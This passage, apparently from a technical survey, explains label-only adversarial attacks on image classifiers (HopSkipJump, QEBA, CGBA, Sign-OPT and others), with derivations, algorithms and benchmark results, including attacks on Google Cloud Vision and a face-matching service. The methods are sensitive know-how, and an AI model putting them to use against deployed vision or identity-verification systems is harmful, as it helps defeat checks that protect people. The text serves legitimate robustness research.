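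The paper shows five examples for each model but gives neither a success rate nor the number of queries, so it is unclear whether the larger perturbations reflect more robust models or shorter attacks. Counting "no name" as a success also makes the task easier than requiring the model to mistake one celebrity for another.

### Smoother proposals

The attack is inefficient mainly because it doesn't use failed proposals to choose where to go next. A failure counts towards the success rate that sets the step sizes, but the next random pattern comes from the same distribution as before. Brunner reports that the attack often tests hundreds of directions before it can advance once. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested taking recent successes and failures into account, and HopSkipJump later used both.

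Another remedy is to choose smooth patterns from the start. If the attacker draws every pixel value independently, the pattern is always fine-grained. Guo and colleagues build smooth patterns from low-frequency waves instead. If they keep only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, they can describe a pattern with 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528. As with the tiles in Bandits, having fewer dimensions helps the attacker if the smooth part of the gradient is long enough, here more than an eighth of the gradient's total length.

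The version with smooth patterns cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of that reduction came from fixing the sideways step at 20% of the distance and dropping the query that follows it, so that each attempt took one query instead of two. The median number of attempts fell from about 2,010 to 1,128.

The smooth version also works against classifiers that compress incoming images as JPEG files or reduce their colour depth. Both treatments remove fine noise, and the original attack made no progress against them. The smooth version reduced the average squared distance per pixel value to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries.

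### The Biased Boundary Attack

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) combined Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like texture from computer graphics, with two other sources of information. How well the noise works depends on its coarseness. When Brunner later tested Perlin noise alone on 200 images, with a limit of 15,000 queries, noise at the best frequency succeeded on 70%. Noise eight times coarser succeeded on only 10%, fewer than the 35% for ordinary noise, because very coarse patterns can't make the detailed changes that most images need.

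The second addition is a mask, which multiplies each value in the pattern by the remaining difference between the current image and the original. If both photographs have the same blue sky, the attack leaves the sky almost unchanged and mostly changes the objects, because any changes to the sky would have to be undone later.

The third is the gradient of a substitute model. The attacker computes it at a point slightly closer to the original, where the label is already correct, and keeps only the sideways part. They then mix it with the random pattern, after scaling both to length 1:

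proposal = (1 − w) × random pattern + w × substitute's direction

With w = 0, the substitute has no influence. With w = 0.5, the proposal typically has a cosine of about 0.7 with the substitute's direction. Much smaller weights also have an effect, because in Inception-v3's 268,203 input dimensions a random pattern's component along that direction is typically about 0.002. Brunner used w = 0.001 in his thesis. If the substitute is a poor match, the random part still lets the attack explore other directions, so the attack usually slows down instead of failing as a transfer attack would.

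Brunner and colleagues tested the additions in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images. Each attack started from the most similar available photograph of the target class and counted as a success when the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 0.05.

| Proposals | Success within 5,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries | Median queries |
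|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 17% | 33% | over 15,000 |
| Ordinary noise and substitute | 19% | 38% | over 15,000 |
| Ordinary noise and mask | 22% | 44% | over 15,000 |
| Smooth noise | 31% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Smooth noise and mask | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Smooth noise, mask and substitute | 48% | 85% | 5,432 |

Smooth noise and the mask account for most of the improvement. The substitute was weak, and a transfer attack using it alone succeeded on only 9% of the images. The label-only version of NES didn't succeed on any image within 15,000 queries.

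A better substitute helped more in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which allowed 1,000 queries for each 64 × 64-pixel image. Against the five strongest defences, smooth noise lowered the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding gradients from two substitutes, one of them adversarially trained, lowered it to 9.5. The entry, which didn't use the mask, came second among the targeted attacks.

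Brunner and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on two photographs sent to Google Cloud Vision. The attack needs only a yes or no after each query, so they could define success themselves. For a picture of a person, the top label had to contain "bear", and words such as "face" and "person" could not appear anywhere in the answer. The attack succeeded after 346 queries, with a visible but modest perturbation. In a street scene, it removed "pedestrian" and related labels after 1,000 queries.

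Better proposals help most at the beginning of an attack. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4, a later network of the same family. After 2,000 queries, the mean distance was 28.4 for the Biased Boundary Attack and 44.5 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the smaller distance, at 11.7 compared with 14.2.

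## Estimating the slope of the boundary from label changes: HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020, uses the failed proposals that the Boundary Attack discards. If a small step from the boundary brings back the original label, the opposite step leads into the misclassified region. The attacker combines a hundred or more of these answers to estimate the gradient of the margin at that point, then takes one long step along it.

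### One round of the attack

Suppose again that the attacker wants the label "dog" and has an image with that label, some distance from the cat photograph. Round number t goes like this:

1. Run a binary search between the image and the original, and keep the endpoint that is still labeled "dog".
2. Draw 100 × √t random directions of length 1. For each one, add a tiny step of length δ in that direction to the boundary image and send the result.
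3. Multiply each direction by +1 if the label is "dog" and by −1 if it isn't, and take the average.
4. Move the boundary image along this average. Try a step as long as the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the result is labeled "dog".
5. Start the next round.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as +1 and the original label as −1.

The binary search takes 26 queries on an ImageNet image, so most queries go into the random steps. A thousand queries are enough for about five rounds and 20,000 for about 42. The attacker can send all the images of step 2 at once, since none of them depends on the answers to the others. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker has to wait for each answer before continuing.

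When minimising the ℓ∞ distance, the attacker moves along the signs of the average instead of the average itself. To return to the boundary, the attacker clips the image towards the original instead of blending the two.

### The estimator in two dimensions

With B for the number of directions and φ for the +1 or −1 that comes from the label, the estimate is

gradient estimate = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) × uᵢ

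This is the NES formula with a plus or minus sign in place of the measured slope. Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the margin rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The attacker, who doesn't know this, tries a step each way along both axes:

| Direction | Part along the true gradient | Label | Direction × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | dog | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | cat | (1, 0) |
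| (0, 1) | 0.8 | dog | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | cat | (0, 1) |

The average is (0.5, 0.5), which points along (0.71, 0.71). Its cosine with the true gradient is 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.99, so the estimate is off by 8 degrees. The labels show only which way to change each value, whereas scores would also have shown that the second value matters more than the first.

The estimate helps the attacker find a boundary image closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 3, whose nearest point is 3 units away. The attacker's boundary image is at (5, 0). A first-round step of 5 units along the estimate leads to (8.54, 3.54). The binary search back towards the original then meets the boundary at (3.22, 1.33), which is 3.49 units from the original instead of 5. With the exact gradient, the distance would have been 3.35.

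### What a label is worth compared with a score

A photograph has far more dimensions than the attacker can test, so the estimate is much worse than in this example. We can roughly calculate how much worse by assuming that the image lies exactly on the boundary and that the boundary is flat within reach of the small steps.

In d dimensions, the part of a random direction that lies along the true gradient has an average size of √(2/(πd)). The weights of +1 and −1 turn all these parts the same way, so over B directions they add up to B × √(2/(πd)). The directions are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the whole sum has a length of about √B. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the cosine:

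cosine ≈ √(2B/(πd))

For score differences along B directions, the cosine is √(B/d), as shown for NES. The cosine for labels is √(2/π) times as large, so a label at the boundary gives about 80% of the directional accuracy of a score difference. The other 20% is lost because a step that barely crosses the boundary counts as much as one that heads straight across. The attacker needs about 1.57 times as many labels as score differences to reach the same accuracy.

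With B = 100 directions and d = 150,528, the cosine is about 0.021 for labels and 0.026 for scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result in *QEBA*. For perpendicular directions and very small steps, the expected cosine is c × √(B/d), where c lies between 2/π (about 0.64) and 1.

Labels can even give a better estimate than scores for the same number of queries, rather than the same number of directions. NES uses two queries for each score difference, so the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient is about 11% lower than with labels. Scores again give the better estimate if the attacker compares every shifted image with the same unshifted one, as ZO-signSGD does.

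The label-only version of NES used 50 labels for each artificial score, and the calculation shows that most of them were unnecessary. But label-only attackers are also at a disadvantage because they must return to the boundary before each estimate and usually start far from the original image. On ResNet-50, Square Attack found misclassified versions of half its images within an ℓ2 distance of 5 after 170 queries. Judging from the results below, HopSkipJump needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to do the same, although the test images were different.

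### How an almost sideways step brings the image closer

An estimate with a cosine of 0.02 is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but a long step along it can still be very effective. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is 0.12 units from the original, and the current image is 40 units from the original. The attacker moves the image 40 units along the estimate. This takes it only 0.8 units (2% of 40) away from the boundary, because the movement is almost entirely sideways. The image is now √(40² + 40²), or about 57 units, from the original.

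But measured along the true gradient, the image is 0.92 units from the original and the boundary is 0.12 units from the original. The line from the image back to the original therefore crosses the boundary after 87% of its length, at a point 7.4 units from the original, so a single round has removed four fifths of the perturbation.

The next round reduces the distance to the original by less, from 7.4 to 4.4. With 141 labels the cosine rises to 0.024, but the step is only 5.2 units long and leads about 0.13 units away from the boundary. As the image approaches the original, sideways movement increases the distance more than movement along the gradient helps reduce it, unless the steps get shorter and the estimates better. HopSkipJump shortens the steps and improves the estimates from round to round. Real boundaries are not flat over 40 units, so the first rounds achieve less in practice than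 in this example.

Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges, but only for a two-class problem in which the attacker knows the true gradient and the steps shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t rate the attack actually uses. Under these conditions, the adversarial image approaches a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary can have several such points, and the attack may end at one that isn't the nearest to the original.

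### When the image is slightly off the boundary

The binary search always leaves the image slightly inside the misclassified region, so the small random steps must be long enough to cross back over the boundary. A random step of length δ typically moves the image only δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, or about δ/388 for an ImageNet image.

The table extends the calculation above to images off the boundary. The first column compares the image's distance from the boundary with the typical movement of δ/√d. The last two columns give the accuracy of the estimate as a percentage of what score differences would achieve.

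| Distance from the boundary | Steps that cross | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| half the typical movement | 31% | 70% | 76% |
| equal to it | 16% | 48% | 66% |
| twice as large | 2% | 11% | 36% |

The plain average suffers because most of its terms have the same sign. If 84 of 100 steps keep the label "dog", the attacker adds up 84 random directions and subtracts 16, and the result contains mostly noise. To reduce the noise, Chen and colleagues subtract the average of the weights, which they call a baseline:

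gradient estimate = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (φᵢ − average φ) × uᵢ

Here the average weight is (84 − 16)/100 = 0.68. Subtracting this baseline gives a weight of 0.32 to each step that keeps the label and −1.68 to each step that loses it, so the rarer answers, which carry more information, count for more. If all 100 labels are the same, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing about the direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline lowers the variance of the estimate when the labels are more lopsided than chance would explain.

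Longer steps would also cross more often, but a longer step is more likely to reach a part of the boundary that has curved away. The direction theorem in the paper puts a limit on the resulting error:

cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8 × squared length of the gradient)

L limits how quickly the gradient of the margin can change from one image to the next. The cosine is between the true gradient and the expected estimate, which is the average over infinitely many batches of directions. It approaches 1 as δ shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the image lies exactly on the boundary and that L is finite nearby. The cosine of 0.02 is consistent with the theorem because it describes a single batch.

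Because this formula multiplies δ by d, Chen and colleagues set the step length δ to the image's distance from the original divided by d. They set the tolerance of the binary search so that the third row of the table is the worst case. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, they used a step ten times this long, and making that step 10 or 100 times longer or shorter lowered the average accuracy of the estimate.

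Steps this small are a problem if the attacker has to upload ordinary image files, because rounding makes nearly all the query images identical. At 10 units from the original, δ is about 0.00007, and a typical pixel value changes by less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest step in an image file. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore round each image before sending it, and use the difference that remains as the direction in the average. This helps only if the original step was large enough that rounding doesn't erase it.

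Random answers near the boundary also interfere with the binary search. Chen and colleagues had to loosen its tolerance when they attacked a classifier that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each image. PopSkipJump, a later variant, is designed for such classifiers.

The attack depends less on smoothness than the theorem does. In one test, the researchers converted handwritten digits to pure black and white and classified them with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no useful gradient. With the black-and-white threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

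### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, using a ResNet-50. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
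| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump found adversarial images closer to the originals with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. After 1,000 queries, its median distance was already below 12.27, the distance at which Guo, Frank and Weinberger consider a perturbation hard to see. Its final median distance of 0.84 corresponds to a typical change of about half a level out of 255 per pixel value.

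The Boundary Attack may have performed worse in these tests than it can, though HopSkipJump would have been ahead either way. In the tests by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, the Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 12.27 units after 4,020 queries, compared with 31.95 after 5,000 here.

The difference is larger for ℓ∞ distances, which the Boundary Attack was not designed to minimise. After 1,000 queries, the median distance for untargeted attacks was 0.057 with HopSkipJump and 0.262 with the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.007 and 0.030.

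Targeted HopSkipJump attacks needed 20,000 queries to reach about the same distance that untargeted ones reached with 1,000. Part of the reason may be that a targeted attack starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a poor choice can trap it at a distant part of the boundary.

### Searching a smaller space: QEBA

According to the formula for the cosine, the attacker can improve the estimate by collecting more labels or by reducing the number of dimensions. QEBA keeps the HopSkipJump cycle but draws its random directions from a space of n = 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the original number. Li, Xu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing this space:

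- They drew noise on a grid of 56 × 56 pixels and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the photograph.
- They combined only the lowest quarter of the wave frequencies in each direction.
- They computed the gradients of five other networks on 280,000 images and extracted the 9,408 directions that best describe them.

As with the tiles in Bandits, this helps only if the chosen space contains enough of the classifier's gradient, here more than a quarter of its length. If ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length inside that space, the expected cosine becomes c × ρ × √(B/n). Li, Xu and colleagues report that ρ can reach 0.5. They put the resulting cosine at about 0.06 for 100 labels, but their formula gives about 0.04. That is still twice the value for the full space, so HopSkipJump would need four times as many labels to match it.

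The comparison used targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier. The table gives the share of attacks that came within 12.27 units of the original photograph.

| Directions drawn from | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixel values (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Enlarged grid | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low frequencies | 42% | 76% | 96% |
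| Other networks' gradients | 36% | 74% | 98% |

Each photograph accounts for two percentage points, so the three versions of QEBA performed about equally well. The third takes far more preparation but showed no visible benefit. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best directions in a space this large.

The QEBA paper also tested the attacks on Face++, a commercial service that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The test used a single pair of faces, and the aim was to make a picture of a woman match a man's face. After more than 6,000 queries, the HopSkipJump image still showed two pairs of eyes, with a typical change of 31 levels per pixel value. The low-frequency version of QEBA had reduced the change to 13 levels.

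### Relying on a flat boundary: qFool and GeoDA

The normal at a point on the boundary is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, which is also the direction of the margin's gradient. If the boundary were flat, the normal would be the same everywhere, so an attacker could estimate it at any boundary point and follow it from the original photograph straight to the nearest misclassified image.

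Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, built qFool on this idea. The attack adds random noise to the original until the label changes, locates the boundary by binary search and estimates the normal from the same kind of signed average as HopSkipJump. It then searches from the original along the estimated normal. It repeats this from the new boundary point, which is closer to the original, so the boundary there should be flatter. On 250 images, the attack never took more than four rounds, and the last round used most of the queries.

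If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along the estimated direction equals the shortest distance divided by the cosine. With 10,000 labels on an ImageNet image, the cosine is about 0.2, so qFool should end about five times as far away as the nearest misclassified image. In a test on 50 images with about 10,000 queries, qFool's distance was 6.5 times that of DeepFool, a white-box attack, on VGG-19 and 25 times on ResNet-50. A flat boundary therefore seems a reasonable approximation for VGG-19 and a poor one for ResNet-50, although qFool also spends some of its queries on the early rounds.

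It still performed much better than the Boundary Attack. On ResNet-50, the typical change per pixel value was 2.6 levels out of 255, compared with 8.6 for the Boundary Attack. Restricting the noise to low frequencies reduced the change to 1.6 levels. On Google Cloud Vision, Liu and colleagues changed the top label of one photograph from "flag" to "sky" with 500 queries, and that of another from "dog like mammal" to "hair" with 1,500.

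In a targeted attack, the starting image is so far from the original that Liu and colleagues no longer treat the boundary between them as flat. They move along the boundary in small steps and estimate its slope again at each one, much as HopSkipJump does. This version made faster progress than the Boundary Attack at first but was no longer ahead at about 100,000 queries.

*GeoDA* (2020) also assumes that the boundary curves little near ordinary images. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, GeoDA treats the boundary near the photograph as a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. The attack works with several distance measures. For ℓ2, *GeoDA* proves that the attack converges to the smallest possible perturbation and calculates how best to divide the queries among the rounds.

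### Searching without a normal, or along a semicircle: SurFree and CGBA

SurFree, from 2021, also approximates the boundary as flat, but it uses that geometry to search in many different directions without estimating the gradient. The attacker avoids the queries needed to find the normal from a batch of labels, but has to choose directions without knowing which way the boundary slopes.

*CGBA* (2023) argues that qFool and GeoDA become less effective when the boundary curves enough. It still uses the estimated normal but changes the search path. The attacker draws a semicircle from the original image to the current boundary image, on the side the normal points towards, and searches for the boundary along this arc by repeatedly halving the angle.

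The semicircle must cross the boundary somewhere, whatever the boundary's shape, because one end has the original label and the other is misclassified. Every point on the arc is also closer to the original image than the current image is, so the search can't make the perturbation larger.

In the two-dimensional example, the semicircular arc from (0, 0) to (5, 0) crosses the boundary at (1.8, 2.4). This is the boundary point nearest the original, exactly 3 units away. HopSkipJump reached a distance of 3.49 in one round. The arc crosses any straight boundary at the point nearest the original because the shortest line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, and by Thales' theorem the corner of that right angle lies on the semicircle.

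In a photograph, the semicircle lies in the plane that contains the estimated normal and the line to the current image, so the search finds the nearest point only within that plane. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), which builds on CGBA, notes that the estimated normal may not be perpendicular to the boundary, since the attacker tests far fewer directions than there are dimensions. In the earlier example with a flat boundary 0.12 units away, the same 100 labels would bring the image from 40 units to 5.9 with CGBA, 6.0 with qFool and 7.4 with HopSkipJump. CGBA's small lead over qFool grows in later rounds because CGBA builds on the distance it has already gained, while each qFool search uses only the labels from its own round.

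Targeted attacks often have to follow narrow, sharply curved regions where most of the arc has the wrong label. *CGBA* proposes a variant, CGBA-H, for these high-curvature boundaries.

### Searching in a compressed image: Latent Geometric Chords

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the semicircle with a smaller search space, as QEBA did with HopSkipJump. The attack uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses an image into a short code, and the second turns the code back into an image. The attacker estimates the normal and follows the semicircle in the space of codes instead of pixels.

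Autoencoders blur fine detail, so the attacker doesn't send the decoded image itself. Each query image is

original photograph + decoded altered code − decoded original code

The two decoded images share most of their blurring, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. Khine and colleagues add only this difference, which they call a chord, to the photograph. When they left this step out, the results were blurred and the colours distorted.

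They also claim that chords double the number of dimensions available to the search. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions in the set of all chords between any two codes. For a particular photograph, one end of the chord is fixed, so the attacker chooses only the other end and gains no extra dimensions.

The researchers attacked four ImageNet networks, using 200 images or image pairs for each. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance for three of the networks after 10,000 queries. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

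| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | VGG-16, untargeted | ViT, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.41 | 1.91 | 3.75 | 18.18 | 9.36 |
| CGBA | 5.32 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 74.10 | 8.29 |
| CGBA-H | 5.79 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 50.85 | 8.46 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 1.77 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 11.16 | 5.63 |

The new attack did best in both targeted columns. In untargeted attacks, it came first on ResNet-50, behind CGBA on ViT, and last on VGG-16. Its advantage is greatest with few queries. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, its untargeted median was 4.5, compared with 19.9 for CGBA and 23.9 for HopSkipJump. Its results are weaker later on, probably because the decoder can't produce every small change that the best perturbation would need.

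Khine and colleagues say the attack reduces the perturbation by a factor of six in targeted attacks. That figure comes from comparing it with CGBA on ResNet-50, where CGBA made hardly any progress. HopSkipJump did much better in the same test, and compared with it the factor is about 1.6. HopSkipJump's results here are also weaker than in the original paper, where its median distance in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 was 9.75 after 1,000 queries. The two tests used different images, so the distances are comparable only within each table.

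The altered images also look more natural. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, the targeted attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 0.96 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJump. But the attacker needs a suitable autoencoder. One trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces, but using an autoencoder of a different design raised the average distance between the original and altered images in targeted attacks on ViT from 6.3 to 10.9.

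To start a targeted attack, the attacker compresses a photograph of the target class into a code and generates an image from that code. If the classifier no longer gives the image the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust the code by following the gradient of a classification loss. An attacker who sees only labels can't get that gradient from the classifier under attack, so they would need a substitute model or another starting photograph.

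## Searching for the direction with the nearest misclassified image: OPT, RayS and their successors

HopSkipJump and its relatives move an image along the decision boundary. Another family of label-only attacks searches for the best direction in which to leave the original image. For each direction θ, the attacker measures how far the image has to move before its label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λ × θ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label

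Here x is the original image and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so λ is the ℓ2 distance travelled. In a targeted attack, only the target label counts. The binary search in the first section measured g for one direction and found the boundary 13.7 units from the original. The nearest misclassified image lies in the direction where g is smallest.

Cheng, Le and colleagues proposed this formulation in 2018 because small changes in the image don't change the label, but small changes in direction do change g. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is at 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 3. The boundary is 5 units away in the direction (1, 0). Turning slightly to (1, 0.1) reduces the distance to 4.43, and turning to (1, −0.1) increases it to 5.80. The attacker obtains each distance from yes-or-no answers alone and compares them to decide which way to turn.

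The distance g usually changes smoothly even if the classifier's scores don't. Cheng, Le and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, whose scores jump and have no gradient, and found imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries. But g can jump too. If a direction only just passes through a misclassified region, a slight turn misses it, and the next region may be much further away. In a targeted attack, many directions never reach the target class, so g is infinite.

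### Guarantees for simpler classifiers

Researchers studied this search problem long before anyone applied it to deep networks. Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who wants to change a message as little as possible so that it passes a filter. The spammer succeeds by finding a message that passes with a change at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. Lowd and Meek showed that if the filter is linear, the number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of features. Their method first reconstructs the filter's boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes this work.

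Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the spammer can evade the filter without reconstructing it. Their result also covers filters for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Suppose a message has two features, both starting at 0, and the spammer wants to keep the total change small, measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature. To find out whether a total change of 4 is enough to pass the filter, the spammer sends (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). If one of them passes, 4 is enough, and the spammer tries a smaller total. If the filter blocks all four and the blocked region is convex, the filter also blocks every message with a total change of 4 or less, because those messages all lie in the square with these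 four as its corners. The spammer then tries a larger total.

Testing each cost takes at most 2D queries, where D is the number of features. If the lowest cost is known to lie between 1 and 100, nine rounds narrow it down to within 1%, for a total of at most 18 queries per feature. If the region of messages that pass is convex instead, it can touch the allowed range between the corners, so testing the corners isn't enough. Nelson and colleagues give a randomised algorithm for that case that also needs only polynomially many queries.

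These guarantees don't apply to deep image classifiers, because the set of images labeled "cat" and the set of all other images may both be non-convex. For example, blending two cat photographs gives a double exposure that may get another label. So even if every corner is labeled "cat", an image between them may be misclassified.

The corner test relies on measuring distance as the sum of the sizes of the changes, because that limit has only 2D corners, two for each of the D features. An ℓ2 limit has no corners, and an ℓ∞ limit has 2 to the power D, one for every pattern of plus and minus signs. The test also finds a solution that changes a single feature, which is rarely enough to get a photograph misclassified because a pixel value can only range from 0 to 1. Even without these problems, 18 queries per feature would come to 2.7 million for an ImageNet image.

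### OPT: measuring the slope of the distance

OPT, the attack that Cheng, Le and colleagues built on g, treats it like a score and follows its slope downhill. The attacker starts with a direction that leads to a misclassified image, turns it slightly at random and measures the distance again:

gradient estimate = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β × u

Here u is a random vector and β is 0.005. The attacker averages the results for 20 random vectors, then turns θ in the direction opposite to that average to reduce the distance. They choose the size of the turn by trying several sizes.

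Each new distance is close to the last one, so the attacker doesn't have to search the whole line again. They start at the old distance, move in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and finish with a binary search. According to *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), each distance still takes tens of queries, and a single gradient estimate takes hundreds.

Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that OPT converges if the boundary is smooth and the distances are measured accurately enough. This guarantee is weaker than Nelson and colleagues' because the attack may end in a direction that no small change improves, even when a better one exists.

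The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | Queries | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | not applicable | 1.94 |

With similar numbers of queries, OPT's distances were about a fifth smaller than the Boundary Attack's. Its advantage was clearer on handwritten digits, where it reached a smaller distance with 52,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 143,000.

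### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Sign-OPT avoids most of these queries by checking only whether a change of direction shortens or lengthens the distance to the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker knows that the boundary is 5 units away along (1, 0). To test the direction (1, 0.1), they send the image 5 units along it, at (4.98, 0.50). The classifier mislabels this image, so the boundary in that direction is less than 5 units away. OPT would have used a binary search to find the distance, 4.43.

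The attacker gives each random vector u a weight of −1 if the distance falls and +1 if it rises, and combines the weighted vectors as in HopSkipJump. The attacker then turns θ in the direction opposite to the result, and needs a binary search only after the turn, to measure the new distance. Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs between a tenth and a fifth as many queries as OPT.

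HopSkipJump tests small steps in any direction from a boundary image, while Sign-OPT tests only images at the same distance from the original. In a comparison by Cheng, Singh and colleagues, HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller perturbations. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* derives the accuracy of Sign-OPT's gradient estimate for perpendicular random directions, and the result matches the earlier calculation for HopSkipJump. With 200 directions on an ImageNet image, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.029.

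Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried combining the answers more carefully, using a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two groups of points) to find a single vector that agrees with every answer. This performed about as well as the simple sum, so the sum probably loses little of the information in the labels.

Their convergence theorem gives only a loose limit on the remaining slope for photographs. The limit includes the term d/√Q, where d is the number of values in the image and Q is the number of directions per round. This term doesn't shrink as the attack continues. For an ImageNet image and 200 directions, it is about 10,600, ignoring an unknown constant.

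### Using a substitute as a hint

In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used the gradient of a pretrained substitute model to guide the search, as in the Biased Boundary Attack. They report that their attack succeeded about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the substitute. According to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure*, both attacks set this weight by experiment. The paper proposes two extensions of Sign-OPT, and the second measures during the attack how useful the substitute is.

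Both need the gradient of g on the substitute, which can't be computed directly because g comes from a binary search. Instead, the attacker finds the substitute's boundary along θ and computes how turning θ would change the substitute's margin at that point. If a turn raises the margin, the point moves into the misclassified region, so the boundary is closer along the new direction. The paper proves that the margin's gradient is proportional to the gradient of g.

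The simpler extension, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the substitute's gradient as one more direction. The attacker uses one query to find out whether moving along it raises or lowers g, then gives it the same weight as each random direction. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true one, combining it with 199 random directions gives an estimate with an expected cosine of about 0.036. This is better than the 0.029 from random directions alone, but much worse than using the substitute's gradient by itself.

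Prior-OPT avoids this by first combining the random directions into one, as Sign-OPT does. The attacker then measures the slope of g along this combined direction and along the substitute's gradient, and weights each direction by its slope. In the example, this raises the cosine to about 0.104. If the substitute is useless, the slope along its gradient is close to zero, so that gradient gets little weight. The method adds a few binary searches per round. The paper reports that the new attacks needed fewer queries than 11 earlier ones on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

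### Looking ahead with momentum

Xu and colleagues improve the way the attacker uses the estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps two directions, the current one θ and a second one m that accumulates earlier turns. Each round has three steps:

1. Mix θ and m to get a lookahead direction. If θ is (1, 0.1), m is (1, 0.5) and m's share is a quarter, the result is (1, 0.2).
2. Estimate the gradient of g at the lookahead direction.
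3. Turn the lookahead direction slightly to get the new θ, and use the same estimate to update m.

With 200 random directions on an ImageNet image, the estimate used for m averages only about 1/1,180 of the true gradient, so Xu and colleagues multiply the estimate by 1,180. This makes it correct on average, but each estimate is still very noisy.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the current distance and the smallest possible one. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T², where T is the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds reduce it to a hundredth. Such rates are normally proved for smooth convex functions, and g is not convex, so the proof is more useful for explaining why momentum should help than for predicting how an attack on a photograph will end. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models, as Prior-OPT does. In their tests, the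 two attacks used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier ones.

### RayS: trying only plus and minus signs

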